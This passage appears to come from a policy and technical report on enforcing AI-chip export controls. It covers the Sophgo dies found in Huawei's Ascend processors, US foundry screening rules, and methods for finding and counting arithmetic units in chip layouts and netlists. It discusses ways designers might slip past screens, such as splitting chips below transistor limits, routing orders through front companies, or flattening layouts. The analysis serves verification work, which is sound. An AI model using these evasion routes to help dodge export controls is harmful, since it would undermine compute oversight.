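### The Sophgo dies in Huawei's processors

The bureau wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". It named no company in that passage, but a prominent case had come to light three months earlier, in October 2024.

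TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor made for the Chinese company Huawei. US rules barred Huawei from buying advanced chips from TSMC without a licence. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, TechInsights clearly matched the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process for high clock speeds. The packaging resembled TSMC's method for joining processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy.

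The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time. It denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. The United States added Sophgo to its restricted list in January 2025.

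The quantities are uncertain but large. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes purchases through shell companies in 2023 and 2024. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's summary, cites analysts who put the stockpile at nearly three million dies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two of these dies in one package. A post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki says TSMC confirmed that dies in recently analysed 910C processors match those it made before it stopped shipping. According to Tom's Hardware, industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, if all the dies went into 910Cs, two million would yield about 750,000 working processors and three million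 about 1.1 million.

TSMC was making a die for Sophgo and could do so without knowing where it would end up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had called it impossible to sneak so complex a design past the foundry through an intermediary. One might expect an experienced foundry to recognise the original Ascend 910 package, which had a compute die, a second die for input and output, and four stacks of HBM, but the Sophgo order was for a die rather than the whole package.

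A screen by node and area would have easily flagged the order. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* used die photographs to find that the 910B's compute die was considerably larger than the original's. The article attributed the die to the Chinese foundry SMIC, which TechInsights' finding contradicts, but this doesn't affect the size comparison. Published measurements are about 456 square millimetres for the original and 665 for the 910B. At 7 nm, the area formula gives 41 billion and 61 billion transistors, both above 30 billion before counting anything else in the package. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC would have had to presume that the chip was controlled. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have rebutted the presumption with a data sheet.

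It is less clear that the 2023 flag would have worked. If the 910B's compute die has about the same transistor density as the A100, which is also made at 7 nm, it has around 44 billion transistors. TSMC could then have concluded that the chip was below the 50 billion threshold. Someone other than TSMC also seems to have added the HBM, so TSMC would have had to notice the memory interface in the layout or ask what the customer planned.

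Neither version of the screen could have shown that the design was Huawei's. TechInsights' teardown exposed the link because someone could compare a die from Huawei's product with one TSMC had made for Sophgo. A registry could allow a similar comparison earlier. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, so a registry covering those years would have held its layout. Inspectors could then have searched Sophgo's file for blocks Huawei had reused. But the two Ascend dies differ a good deal, and no one has shown that such a search would have found a match.

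### The narrowing of November 2026

Large dies are easy to detect, so the obvious way to avoid detection is to order smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the presumption in November 2026, leaving designers in countries that need licences for advanced AI chips with fewer ways to rebut it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers who are neither approved nor authorised, and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

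이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, that foundries and packaging companies can no longer use the transistor count to clear a chip if its designer or the designer's parent is in China, Russia or another country on the US lists of concern. The same applies if either is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These chips can now be cleared only by the designer's own attestation, and the designer must be approved or authorised to give it. According to the report, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

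Smaller design companies without approved status had reportedly been the main users of the transistor test. An honest start-up in Singapore with a small chip made at 12 nm now faces the same presumption as a front company with an accelerator. Under the January 2025 rule, design companies with headquarters or a parent in China cannot become approved or authorised. Unless the bureau has relaxed that bar, they cannot rebut the presumption, however small the chip.

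The United States now judges the chip designers it trusts least by who they are instead of by transistor count. This can work for a country controlling its own technology, but a treaty could hardly adopt it. China would not join an agreement that presumed every advanced Chinese chip to be an AI accelerator while accepting American data sheets. Treaty inspectors would have to apply the same physical tests to every party, including parties with the means to design around those tests. They could use the node and area screen to decide which files to read first, but they would also have to read closely at least some of the files that passed.

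### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American industry's revenue, asked the bureau to relax the January 2025 rule in several ways. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but some of the requests point to real problems with the screen.

One of the association's proposals was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. As a fallback, it suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies. At 5 nm, a chip with 10 billion transistors has a die of about 72 square millimetres. At the H200's performance density, that die would have a TPP of about 1,400, just below every limit in the entry. The proposal therefore works well for chips of that generation, and 10 billion is a safer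 limit for clearing chips than the bureau's own 30 billion.

It works less well for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 at 4 bits on roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 37. A 72-square-millimetre die at that density would have a TPP of about 2,700, which is in the upper tier. The fallback is therefore better. A small die with no HBM interface and no fast connection to other dies is poorly suited to building a large accelerator, whatever its TPP.

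The association also complained that the rule doesn't mention dummy transistors, and asked the bureau to exclude them. Dummy transistors do no computing. Designers add them so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The request makes no sense for the area formula, which multiplies transistor density by die area and so counts dummy transistors and even empty space. Excluding dummy transistors could only change a count taken from the layout file, and the bureau's wording for that count, "both active and passive" transistors, appears to include them.

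Inspectors would do better to include dummy transistors in the count. A layout tool can recognise most of them because they have no useful connection to the rest of the circuit, but someone would have to check that each excluded transistor was idle. That would mean rebuilding part of the netlist, which is too much work for a quick screen. Excluding dummies would also lower the count and clear more chips, and wrongly clearing a chip is more dangerous than wrongly flagging one.

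The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch typically contains a few hundred dies of each design. In case the bureau insisted on some control, the association proposed exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each shared run. That is too many for a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would require monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. If all 600 dies stayed just under the limit of 30 billion transistors and had the H200's performance density, together they would equal about 160 H100s, and the customer could get more by joining another run.

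A prototype is also the first appearance of a new design, so a registry that excluded prototypes would lose its earliest warning. The association also asked to exempt the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes. The case for that exemption is stronger, provided the foundry gets the chips back after packaging.

The most serious objection concerns timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised and another company does the packaging, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafers. The association points out that there is no finished product to examine at that point. The packaging company can attest only to the design it plans to build, and it needs technical details from the foundry to do that. A design registry would have the same problem, since companies make their entries before the wafers exist. Inspectors could be nearly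 certain of the die's node and area, but the total transistor count and the presence of HBM would depend on whether the company followed its packaging plan.

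## Recognising matrix-multiply arrays in a layout

The layout of a leading-edge chip describes many billions of shapes, too many for anyone to look through. But an accelerator gets its speed by repeating a small circuit tens of thousands of times. Software is good at finding this repetition, though it is harder to tell what the repeated circuit does.

### How a layout file is organised

Calma created the GDSII format, and its *GDSII Stream Format Manual* (1987) describes a layout as a library of "structures", which engineers now usually call cells. A cell has a name and can contain polygons, wires, text labels and references to other cells. A single reference places one copy of a cell at a given point, mirrored or rotated if necessary. An array reference places a grid of copies. It needs only the cell's name, the numbers of columns and rows (up to 32,767 of each), and three points that set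 the grid's corner and its spacing in each direction.

A layout file can store a grid of 65,536 identical circuits as one short entry. Cells can also contain other cells, so a program can count the copies of any cell without analysing the circuits, by multiplying the number of copies at each level from the top down. For example, *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) models the full die of Nvidia's A100 as 128 processors, each with four 16-by-16 arrays. If the layout had a cell for each of those levels, the program would multiply 128 × 4 × 256 and get 131,072 MAC units.

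Designers usually let placement software arrange all the gates of a block at once, so a MAC unit often has no cell of its own. Its gates are mixed with those of its neighbours, and two MAC units with the same logic can have different shapes. Exact copies appear at a higher level, where designers finish a block once and place it many times. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research design called Ramora, whose compute area consists of 32 copies of one tile in an 8-by-4 grid. Someone counting references to the tile in a layout file of this design would get 32, but would still have to work out how much arithmetic hardware each tile contained.

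### Finding repeats in a flattened file

A designer can also remove the hierarchy by flattening it. *Flatten Cells*, a manual page for the free layout editor KLayout, describes flattening a cell as deleting it and putting its contents in every place that used it. The chip is unchanged, but the file no longer contains any references to count. Flattening is not suspicious in itself, because ordinary processing when preparing photomasks can also damage the hierarchy.

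Inspectors would then have to find the repeats from the shapes. In a simple method, software slides a small window across the layout and records how the shapes inside are arranged. It groups windows with identical arrangements, checks whether they are evenly spaced, and enlarges the window until the copies stop matching. The largest window that still matches is the repeated block.

Cadence Taiwan's *Array Structure Recognition* (2001), the brief for a student programming contest, defines arrays so strictly that software following it could miss real ones. Contestants had to group repeated cells into rectangular arrays in which every copy faced the same way. In the worked example, a region with twelve identical cells doesn't count as an array because other cells lie irregularly among them. Real arrays have similar interruptions because designers insert clock circuits between the units. Designers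 also often mirror alternate rows so that neighbours can share power lines. Inspectors' software would have to allow for gaps and test mirrored and rotated copies.

Chen, Shiely and Young (2019), in *Fast detection of largest repeating layout pattern*, found the largest repeats in flat layouts of hundreds of thousands of polygons, using reasonable time and memory. A large accelerator has at least a hundred thousand times as many polygons. However, companies that prepare masks have a strong commercial reason to find repeats across a full chip, because they can correct one copy of a block for optical distortion and reuse the result for the others. Engineers in that field have built software that divides a full chip among hundreds of processors and finds repeats of any shape. Synopsys (2025), a large maker of chip-design software, presented a paper on the same task at a lithography conference.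 Flattening would therefore probably make inspectors use more computing time but hide little from them.

Analysts looking for the repeated blocks of an array would do best to search the transistors and the lowest wires. Long wires cross over the blocks on the upper layers, and software fills the gaps there with dummy metal, so two blocks that are identical underneath may differ higher up.

### What the arrays look like

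Google's first TPU has the easiest kind of array to recognise. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a single systolic array of 256 by 256 MAC units for 8-bit numbers. The chip loads the model's weights into the array from the top and holds them there. Data enters from the left and moves across from unit to unit, and the sums collect in a memory below the array. Since the units need only short wires to their neighbours, a rectangular grid is the natural layout.

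The array needs a large memory to keep it supplied with data. Google gave the TPU a 24-megabyte buffer, a size it chose partly to match the spacing of the array's rows. The buffer takes up almost a third of the die, the array a quarter, and control logic just 2%, so two very regular regions cover more than half the chip.

A GPU has no such grid, because its tensor cores are spread over the whole die. According to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), an early Nvidia tensor core multiplied 4-by-4 matrices and did 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. Two of them shared a block with 8 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers, 16 for 32-bit numbers, 8 for integers and one for special functions. The H100's die has 576 tensor cores, according to TechPowerUp, or four in each of its 144 processors. Each quarter of a processor also has its own scheduler and 16,384 registers, according to The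 Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*, which also describes Nvidia as deliberately vague about how the tensor core works inside.

In a GPU's layout, inspectors would find many copies of a processor that is itself a mixture of circuits. The copies are easy to see in AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2016* (2016), which points out that readers can count 30 pairs of processors on a lightly coloured photograph of Nvidia's GP100, a data-centre chip. But a games chip looks much the same. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* describes the die of the RTX 5090 games card as 12 groups of processors around a central block of cache memory. Repetition shows that a chip does many things in parallel, as do several kinds of chip that are not accelerators.

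Memory repeats even more regularly than arithmetic, but on a much smaller scale. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the densest on-chip memory cell stores one bit and occupies about 0.027 square micrometres. The cells repeat in both directions, with strips of addressing and read-out circuits along the edges of the block. A MAC unit is more than a thousand times as large, so inspectors could tell the two apart by the spacing of the repeats.

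Control logic lacks the regular spacing of a matrix-multiply array. It consists of standard cells in rows of equal height, in no particular order. An array that software has placed as a single block can look similar at first glance, but an unusually large share of its cells are adders and registers. Inspectors with the foundry's cell library could count those cells. A high count would suggest arithmetic, but only the connections in the netlist can prove what a block computes.

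Analog circuits stand out because designers still arrange many of them by hand, with larger transistors and visible capacitors and resistors. *ReLay* (2026), which recovers the structure of flattened analog layouts, gives the example of a mirror-image pair of transistors inside a protective ring. Inspectors would expect to find analog circuits in clock generators and in the interfaces at the edge of the die.

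### How much of the die does arithmetic

Published floorplans show roughly how designers divide up a die. The table compares the TPU with two chips that Scheffler and colleagues describe. Occamy is their own 12 nm research processor for scientific computing and AI, made of two small chiplets. The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre accelerator with two very large dies.

| Share of die area | TPU v1 | Occamy chiplet | B200 |
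|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 30% | 39% | about 46% |
| Separate data buffers | 37% | Not given | Not given |
| Memory and link interfaces | 10% | 36% | Not given |

"Compute" means something different in each column. In the TPU it is mostly the array, while in Occamy it includes wiring between the cores and their local memory. Occamy's cores alone take up about 14% of the chiplet, and the arithmetic units are only part of each core. Scheffler and colleagues estimated the B200's share from a picture Nvidia published, in which 737 of 1,600 square millimetres appeared to be compute.

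These shares don't help much in classifying a chip. A phone processor or a network chip might easily devote a third of its die to logic, and Occamy's interfaces take up a large share partly because the chip is small. The shares do show that inspectors should not count a whole die, or even its whole compute area, as arithmetic circuits.

### An upper bound from area

If inspectors can't tell which logic is arithmetic, they can still calculate how many MAC units would fit:

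Maximum MAC units = area that could hold arithmetic ÷ smallest plausible area of one MAC unit

The A100 is a good test because its full die is known to have 131,072 16-bit MAC units. According to *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, the die measures 826 square millimetres, and the interface and controller for each HBM stack take up about 16 square millimetres. The six on the die take up about 97 in total, leaving about 729 square millimetres that could hold arithmetic circuits.

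The area of one MAC unit is harder to estimate because few figures for small units at 7 nm have been published. The same paper gives an area of 7,116 square micrometres for a 64-bit floating-point unit. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and a standard 16-bit one has 11, so the smaller unit should need about 4% of the area, or about 307 square micrometres.

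Counting gates gives a much lower figure. A textbook 11-bit multiplier has 121 AND gates and 110 adders. At 6 transistors per AND gate and 28 per adder, that is about 3,800 transistors, which fit into 42 square micrometres at the 7 nm process's full density of 91 million transistors per square millimetre. This leaves out the registers and the adder for the running total, so a working unit is unlikely to be smaller.

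At 307 square micrometres per unit, at most 2.4 million MAC units would fit on the A100's die, 18 times the real number. At 42 square micrometres, the bound is 17 million, more than 130 times the real number. These bounds are so high because most of a GPU's area is used for other things. At 307 square micrometres each, the A100's actual MAC units would take up only about 5% of the die.

Such a loose bound can clear very few chips. Assuming a cautious clock speed of 3 GHz, a chip needs about 16,700 16-bit MAC units to reach a TPP of 1,600. These would fit into 5 square millimetres at the larger unit size and less than 1 at the smaller. A 7 nm chip would therefore pass only if inspectors could account for nearly all its logic in some other way, and few large chips would meet that condition.

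The calculation works better once inspectors have found the outline of an array. Jouppi and colleagues did not publish the exact size of the first TPU, but they put its die at no more than half of an Intel processor's 662 square millimetres. The array takes up about a quarter of the die, or at most 83 square millimetres. Scaling the 64-bit unit down to 8 binary digits gives 162 square micrometres at 7 nm. The TPU was made at 28 nm, where Nvidia's dies had about a fifth of the A100's transistor density, so each unit would take up about 810 square micrometres. An inspector would therefore estimate at most 102,000 MAC units. This is up to 56% above the real number, 65,536, but close enough to be useful.

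The error could be larger for other chips, because transistor density varies between products made at the same node. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* lists hand-drawn circuits among the causes. According to Jouppi and colleagues, a standard 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes six times the area of an 8-bit integer one, so 307 square micrometres may be well below the size of a real 16-bit unit. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for AI, has only 8 significant bits, so a multiplier for it needs about half the area of one for the standard format. Both count equally towards TPP, so a safe bound for an unfamiliar chip would have to assume bfloat16.

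For a GPU, inspectors would first have to identify the tensor core within each processor. Specialists already sell floorplan analyses of such chips, including TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*. A treaty body could hire similar experts, who would have exact shapes from the layout data.

### Comparing a new layout with known accelerators

Inspectors could also check whether a block resembles one from a known accelerator, without first working out what the block does. Cadence (2017), a maker of chip-design software, describes a tool that could do much of this. It moves a window across a reference layout, splits the contents into small patterns, and stores every pattern with its dimensions. Engineers can then compare the catalogue with another chip's. The tool represents each pattern as a small grid of ones and zeros marking where the shapes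 are. The grid leaves out distances, so it stays the same if every shape shrinks in proportion.

Moving a design to another process node changes more than its scale, however. The new node's cell library draws the same gates differently, and engineers normally repeat synthesis, placement and routing. Much smaller changes can also show up in a layout comparison. Cadence (2016) catalogued the patterns in one digital block and compared them with the rest of the same chip. The software flagged new patterns in memory and custom circuits, as expected, but also where engineers had used another cell library or only changed the routing software's settings.

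Small patterns can mislead in the other direction too. Two chips that use the same cell library will have most of their small patterns in common, even if one is an accelerator and the other a modem. A high score might show only that both companies bought the same library. Inspectors would need to compare layouts at several scales:

| Change to a known design | Exact shapes of blocks | Small patterns | Number and arrangement of blocks |
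|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a finished block | Match | Match | Match for that block |
| New routing only | Match in the transistor layers | Partial match | Match |
| New placement at the same node | No match | Match, mostly because of the library | Probable match |
| Move to another node | No match | Weak match | Probable match |

These entries are inferences from how designers produce layouts, and no one seems to have tested them on accelerators. An exact match would be strong evidence that designers had reused a finished block. The arrangement of blocks would survive more changes, because a company that moves a design to a new node often keeps the number of processors in each group and the memory beside them. But the arrangement is less distinctive, since games chips and data-centre GPUs resemble each other.

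The search would only find designs similar to chips already on file. The registry would need layouts of accelerators that companies designed before the treaty, and even then a new kind of accelerator might not match any of them. A close match would be a good reason to examine a design, but finding no match would not be a good reason to clear it.

### Published attempts to classify circuits

Researchers have trained software to recognise circuits from layouts, but on a far smaller scale. In *THEIA*, Chiari, Viola and colleagues (2026) generated about 30,000 layouts of analog components and circuits, turned them into images, and trained two vision-language models (which take in pictures and text) to answer questions about them. The trained models correctly identified which of six basic circuits an image showed in 84% and 85% of cases. When a layout contained several of these circuits, the models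 identified the mixture correctly in 81% and 91% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model from late 2025 that was not trained for this task, scored 83% on single circuits but 10% on mixtures. More recent models might do much better.

A simpler approach did better on single circuits. *Inspector* (2026) uses convolutional networks, an older and smaller type of image classifier. Chiari and colleagues report that these networks identified 91% of the basic circuits.

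These results do not come close to showing that a model could recognise an accelerator. The mixed layouts had about 22 components on average, and every layout used the same 130 nm process. One model counted components correctly in 83% of test cases, but in only 74% when the layouts came from a different generator. Ordinary software can count shapes exactly, so inspectors would not need a vision model for that. A vision model might be more useful for suggesting what an unfamiliar block could be, which an engineer could then check.

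Most work on digital chips starts from a physical chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. One established technique compares each region of a chip image with a library of reference pictures of standard cells. If no library is available, software can build one by looking for recurring patterns. Both techniques should be easier with a registered layout, because the inspector doesn't have to strip the chip, photograph its layers and join up the images. But the review found a widening gap between academic research and modern process nodes. The reviewers tested all 30 sets of tools and data that the papers had published, and could reproduce the key results with only seven.

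No public system appears to have been tested on telling accelerators from other chips by their layouts. The main obstacle is probably a lack of data, since companies keep the layouts of their large chips secret. Researchers could use open designs instead. Scheffler and colleagues publish the hardware description code of their processors' logic, and other groups have released code for many kinds of chip. A research team could turn each design into several layouts, using different cell libraries, routing settings and process nodes, and then test whether a classifier recognised designs it had not seen before. The team would have to use old nodes, because foundries have released open design kits only for 55 nm and above, but the experiment would still show how often moving a design to a smaller node or changing its routing causes the classifier to misidentify it.

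## Identifying and counting arithmetic units in a netlist

Repetition in a layout can lead inspectors to a suspicious block, but they need the netlist to prove that the block multiplies. Hardware security engineers have long had to work out what unlabelled netlists compute, because they search chips for stolen designs and hidden malicious circuits. Their procedure is fairly standard, and most of it would work for counting MAC units.

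### The procedure

The first step is to partition the netlist. Software treats it as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as links, and divides it into groups of gates that probably belong together. In their review of hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ and colleagues describe two common clues. Gates in the same module usually have more connections with each other than with the rest of the chip, and placement software tends to put them close together. Inspectors with the layout would know every gate's exact position.

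Next, software groups single bits into words. A 16-bit number appears in the netlist as 16 one-bit registers with meaningless names. Bits of the same number usually share control signals, such as the one that makes a register store a new value. They also tend to pass through similar logic between the same groups of registers.

The third step is to propose what each block does. Software compares the block with a library of known circuits or looks for typical structures, such as the carry chain in an adder. It also has to work out which bit of which operand each wire carries, because it can't compare a block with a reference multiplier until it has matched their inputs.

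The last step is formal equivalence checking. Software connects the unknown block and the reference multiplier to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 if the two results differ. A SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist, then searches for inputs that produce a 1. If it proves there are none, the block is a multiplier.

Proving that a group of gates is a multiplier should be easy for AI chips, because their multipliers are small. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. An 11-bit one, the size needed for standard 16-bit floating-point numbers, has about 4.2 million, and a computer could try them all. Finding exactly which gates make up the multiplier is much harder.

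*Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) describes HAL, a free tool that loads a netlist as a graph, displays it, and lets an analyst mark groups of gates as modules or run scripts on them. It works with any gate library. Its plugin system lets people under confidentiality agreements keep their own code private while sharing the core. Treaty inspectors might prefer to keep only the netlist secret and let every party examine all the code. The published demonstrations used HAL to extract control logic and find hidden watermarks, so inspectors would have to add their own software for counting multipliers.

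### What a small multiplier looks like

Take a multiplier for two 2-bit numbers, a and b, with low bits a0 and b0 and high bits a1 and b1. Four AND gates produce every product of one bit from a and one from b. The circuit then adds the products that have the same place value, as in long multiplication. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so the four bits of the result are:

- p0 = a0 AND b0
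- p1 = (a1 AND b0) XOR (a0 AND b1)
- p2 = (a1 AND b1) XOR c
- p3 = (a1 AND b1) AND c

Here c is the carry from the second column, (a1 AND b0) AND (a0 AND b1). For 3 times 3, all four input bits are 1, and the result is 1001, which is nine in binary.

To add two bits, a circuit uses an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate on the same two wires for the carry. Larger multipliers mostly add three bits at a time. The sum is then the XOR of all three bits, and the carry is their majority function, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Software can search a netlist for XOR and majority functions that share the same three inputs. It can calculate what any small group of gates computes, so it can recognize these functions whichever gates implement them.

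The same kind of calculation reveals the operand width. In a 4-bit multiplier, the eight output bits follow this pattern:

| Output bit | p0 | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 | p7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit products with that place value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Input bits that can change the output | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The largest column has as many products as each operand has bits. Multipliers that use Booth encoding, which handles several bits of one operand at a time, don't have these columns. The last row holds for every correct 4-bit multiplier, regardless of its design, and the number of inputs that affect each output rises by two per output until it reaches twice the operand width. Counting the outputs that each input can change also gives the order of the inputs, since a0 can change all eight and a3 only the upper five.

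A multiplier's width can differ from the bit length that TPP uses. A floating-point unit multiplies only the significant digits of its numbers and adds their exponents, which set the scale, in a separate adder. A multiplier for the 16-bit format bfloat16 is therefore 8 bits wide, the same as one for 8-bit integers, but counts twice as much towards TPP. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look for the exponent adder, or follow the operands back to their registers and count the bits there.

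### Graph neural networks

Searches for exact patterns can fail when synthesis has merged or rearranged the gates, so many researchers use graph neural networks. Such a network starts with a short list of numbers for each gate, describing its type and connections. In each round, it combines every gate's numbers with those of the gates wired to it, so after two rounds they also reflect gates two connections away. It then uses the numbers to choose a label, such as "adder" or "multiplier". Researchers train the network on circuits whose labels they already know.

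In *GNN-RE*, Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to label every gate as part of an adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator or control logic. They made most of the circuits themselves. The largest collection had 37 designs and 104,727 gates, and the network correctly labelled 98.87% of the 6,538 gates kept for testing. A simpler classifier that used the same description of each gate, but passed no information between neighbouring gates, was correct for 81.43%. The most common mistake was to label a multiplier's gates as an adder's, which is understandable because a multiplier consists largely of adders.

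This accuracy is better for counting multipliers than for proving what they are. A textbook 11-bit multiplier has about 670 gates if each adder counts as five gates, so an error rate of 1.2% would mislabel about eight of them. Even one mislabelled gate could make an equivalence check fail, because the check needs the block's exact boundary. But a majority vote among the gates would still identify the block. On a standard 16-bit multiplier, GNN-RE labelled 89% of the gates correctly and the rest as an adder, so the vote gave the right answer.

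GNN-RE does much worse on approximate arithmetic, which saves area by allowing small errors in the result. AI chip designers have some reason to use it, since neural networks often tolerate such errors. In *AppGNN*, Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) found that GNN-RE's average accuracy fell from 98% on exact adders to 53% on approximate adders designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Accuracy rose to 81% when they trained a new network on exact adders with parts removed, either at random or working back from the outputs. Adding one family of approximate adders to GNN-RE's training data instead raised it to nearly 90%.

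AppGNN did not help much with multipliers, which matter more here. GNN-RE had lost less accuracy on approximate multipliers to begin with, and AppGNN did 14 percentage points worse than GNN-RE on the evolved ones. Approximate multipliers would also fail an equivalence check against an exact one. Inspectors could instead try every input and measure how far the results were from the true products, but a treaty would have to specify how inaccurate a circuit could be and still count as a multiplier.

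*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph neural network with formal proof. A multiplier forms the bit products, reduces them to two rows, and adds those rows. ReVEAL identifies the design used at each of these three stages and picks a reference multiplier that has the same designs and that other software has already proved correct. It then checks that the two multipliers are equivalent, which is usually much faster when their structures are similar.

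Chen and colleagues trained the network on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits and tested it on multipliers of 64, 128 and 256 bits, after optimising them with standard synthesis software. ReVEAL identified the first two stages correctly every time and the third in 85% of cases. The equivalence check often still succeeded when ReVEAL got the third stage wrong, but it ran out of time when the researchers deliberately chose the wrong design for the second stage. In the main comparison with other tools, ReVEAL proved 255 of 256 multipliers correct. The researchers also introduced faults into some multipliers by rewiring a few gates, and the equivalence check detected every faulty multiplier.

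These multipliers are much wider than the ones in AI chips, so the proofs were harder than those an inspector would need. But each test circuit was a single multiplier with nothing around it, which made the task easier. Chen and colleagues leave MAC units to future work.

Graph neural networks also lose accuracy when the same function is built from different gates, as Zhao and Shamsi (2022) showed in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*. Retraining and information about what the gates compute recover part of the loss. Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) write in *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* that users may be reluctant to trust labels that come without an explanation. A state accused of violating a treaty would be even more reluctant, so inspectors could use the labels to decide where to look but would need a proof to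 support an accusation.

### Language models

Two papers from November 2026 use language models to turn gates back into readable hardware description code. In *RTLREX* (2026), the model chooses which analysis tools to run, writes code from their results, and revises it when a check fails. Separate software then proves that the code matches the original circuit. The system recovered equivalent code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design-software contest, more than the best earlier method did.

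*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) shows that language models do much better when the netlist is divided first. With the whole netlist in the prompt, they succeeded in only 6 of 21 combinations of model and design. They succeeded in 17 when software first cut the netlist into pieces, each with all the logic that determines a register's next value. Because a model could pass the equivalence proof by copying the gates into code one by one, the researchers also required the code to be much more compact than the netlist.

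This approach suits inspectors because a wrong guess by the model fails the proof and does no harm. A correct guess could turn hundreds of gates back into one line of code with a multiplication operator. The contest circuits are much simpler than a tensor core with hundreds of multipliers, but a model would need to solve each repeated piece of an accelerator only once.

### From test circuits to a whole chip

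The 2026 review by Karadağ and colleagues is a good guide to how reliable this research is. They searched databases and followed citations until they found almost nothing new, then selected from 973 papers the 187 that were mainly about recovering or analysing netlists. When a published set of tools or data didn't work immediately, research assistants spent at least six hours on it. The team could test only 18 papers, and reproduced the key results of seven.

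GNN-RE and AppGNN are among the 11 papers whose results the reviewers could not reproduce. Most of these failures came from missing netlists, data or scoring software, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. Reproduction went a little better for work on arithmetic. Five of the seven successful reproductions concern netlist analysis, and two of those recover adders from ungrouped gates, which is close to what inspectors would need.

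The reviewers also criticise the netlists that researchers use for testing. Almost every method assumes a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for one recovered from photographs of a chip. This objection mostly disappears for a registry, which would hold the designer's own file, but others still apply. Some methods need a netlist already divided perfectly into modules. Synthesis often merges logic across module boundaries, but GNN-RE's test circuits had no logic merged this way. Other researchers tested their methods on netlists that contained only arithmetic, so the tests could not show whether control logic would be misidentified as a multiplier.

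Real chips are also much larger. Nvidia's GH100, the die in the H100, has 294,912 16-bit MAC units. If built to a textbook design, their multipliers alone would have about 200 million gates, roughly 1,900 times as many as GNN-RE's largest collection. Alrahis and colleagues needed 1,090 seconds to prepare that collection for the neural network. At that rate, preparing the GH100's multipliers would take one computer about 24 days.

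Repeated tensor cores make the problem much smaller, because an inspector could analyse one closely and then have software confirm that the others have the same gates and connections. The multipliers in a single tensor core would have about 340,000 gates, about three times the size of the test collection, and would take an hour to prepare. This approach should work if the designer finished one processor and copied it, as GPU designers generally do. If the designer ran synthesis on the whole chip at once, the copies might differ, and the inspector would have to prove more of them separately.

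A company could save inspectors much of the search by pointing out its MAC units. Inspectors would then have to prove that each block was what the company said, which would give them a minimum number of MAC units. To clear a chip they need a maximum, so they would also have to show that the rest of the logic contained few other multipliers.

Counting leftover adders is a rough way to do this. If software finds a million adders outside the declared arrays, they could form at most about 17,900 bfloat16 multipliers, since a textbook 8-bit multiplier needs 56 adders. At 1.5 GHz, a chip needs about 33,000 16-bit MAC units to reach a TPP of 1,600, so the leftover adders alone would not be enough. But the margin is thin, because Booth encoding roughly halves the number of adders per multiplier, and synthesis can alter some adders so much that the search misses them.

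### Counting the MAC units on Nvidia's GH100

The full GH100 die has 144 processors with four tensor cores each, or 576 tensor cores. A tensor core in the older A100 completes 256 16-bit multiply-accumulates per tick of the clock. Nvidia describes the H100's as twice as fast at the same clock speed, which makes 512:
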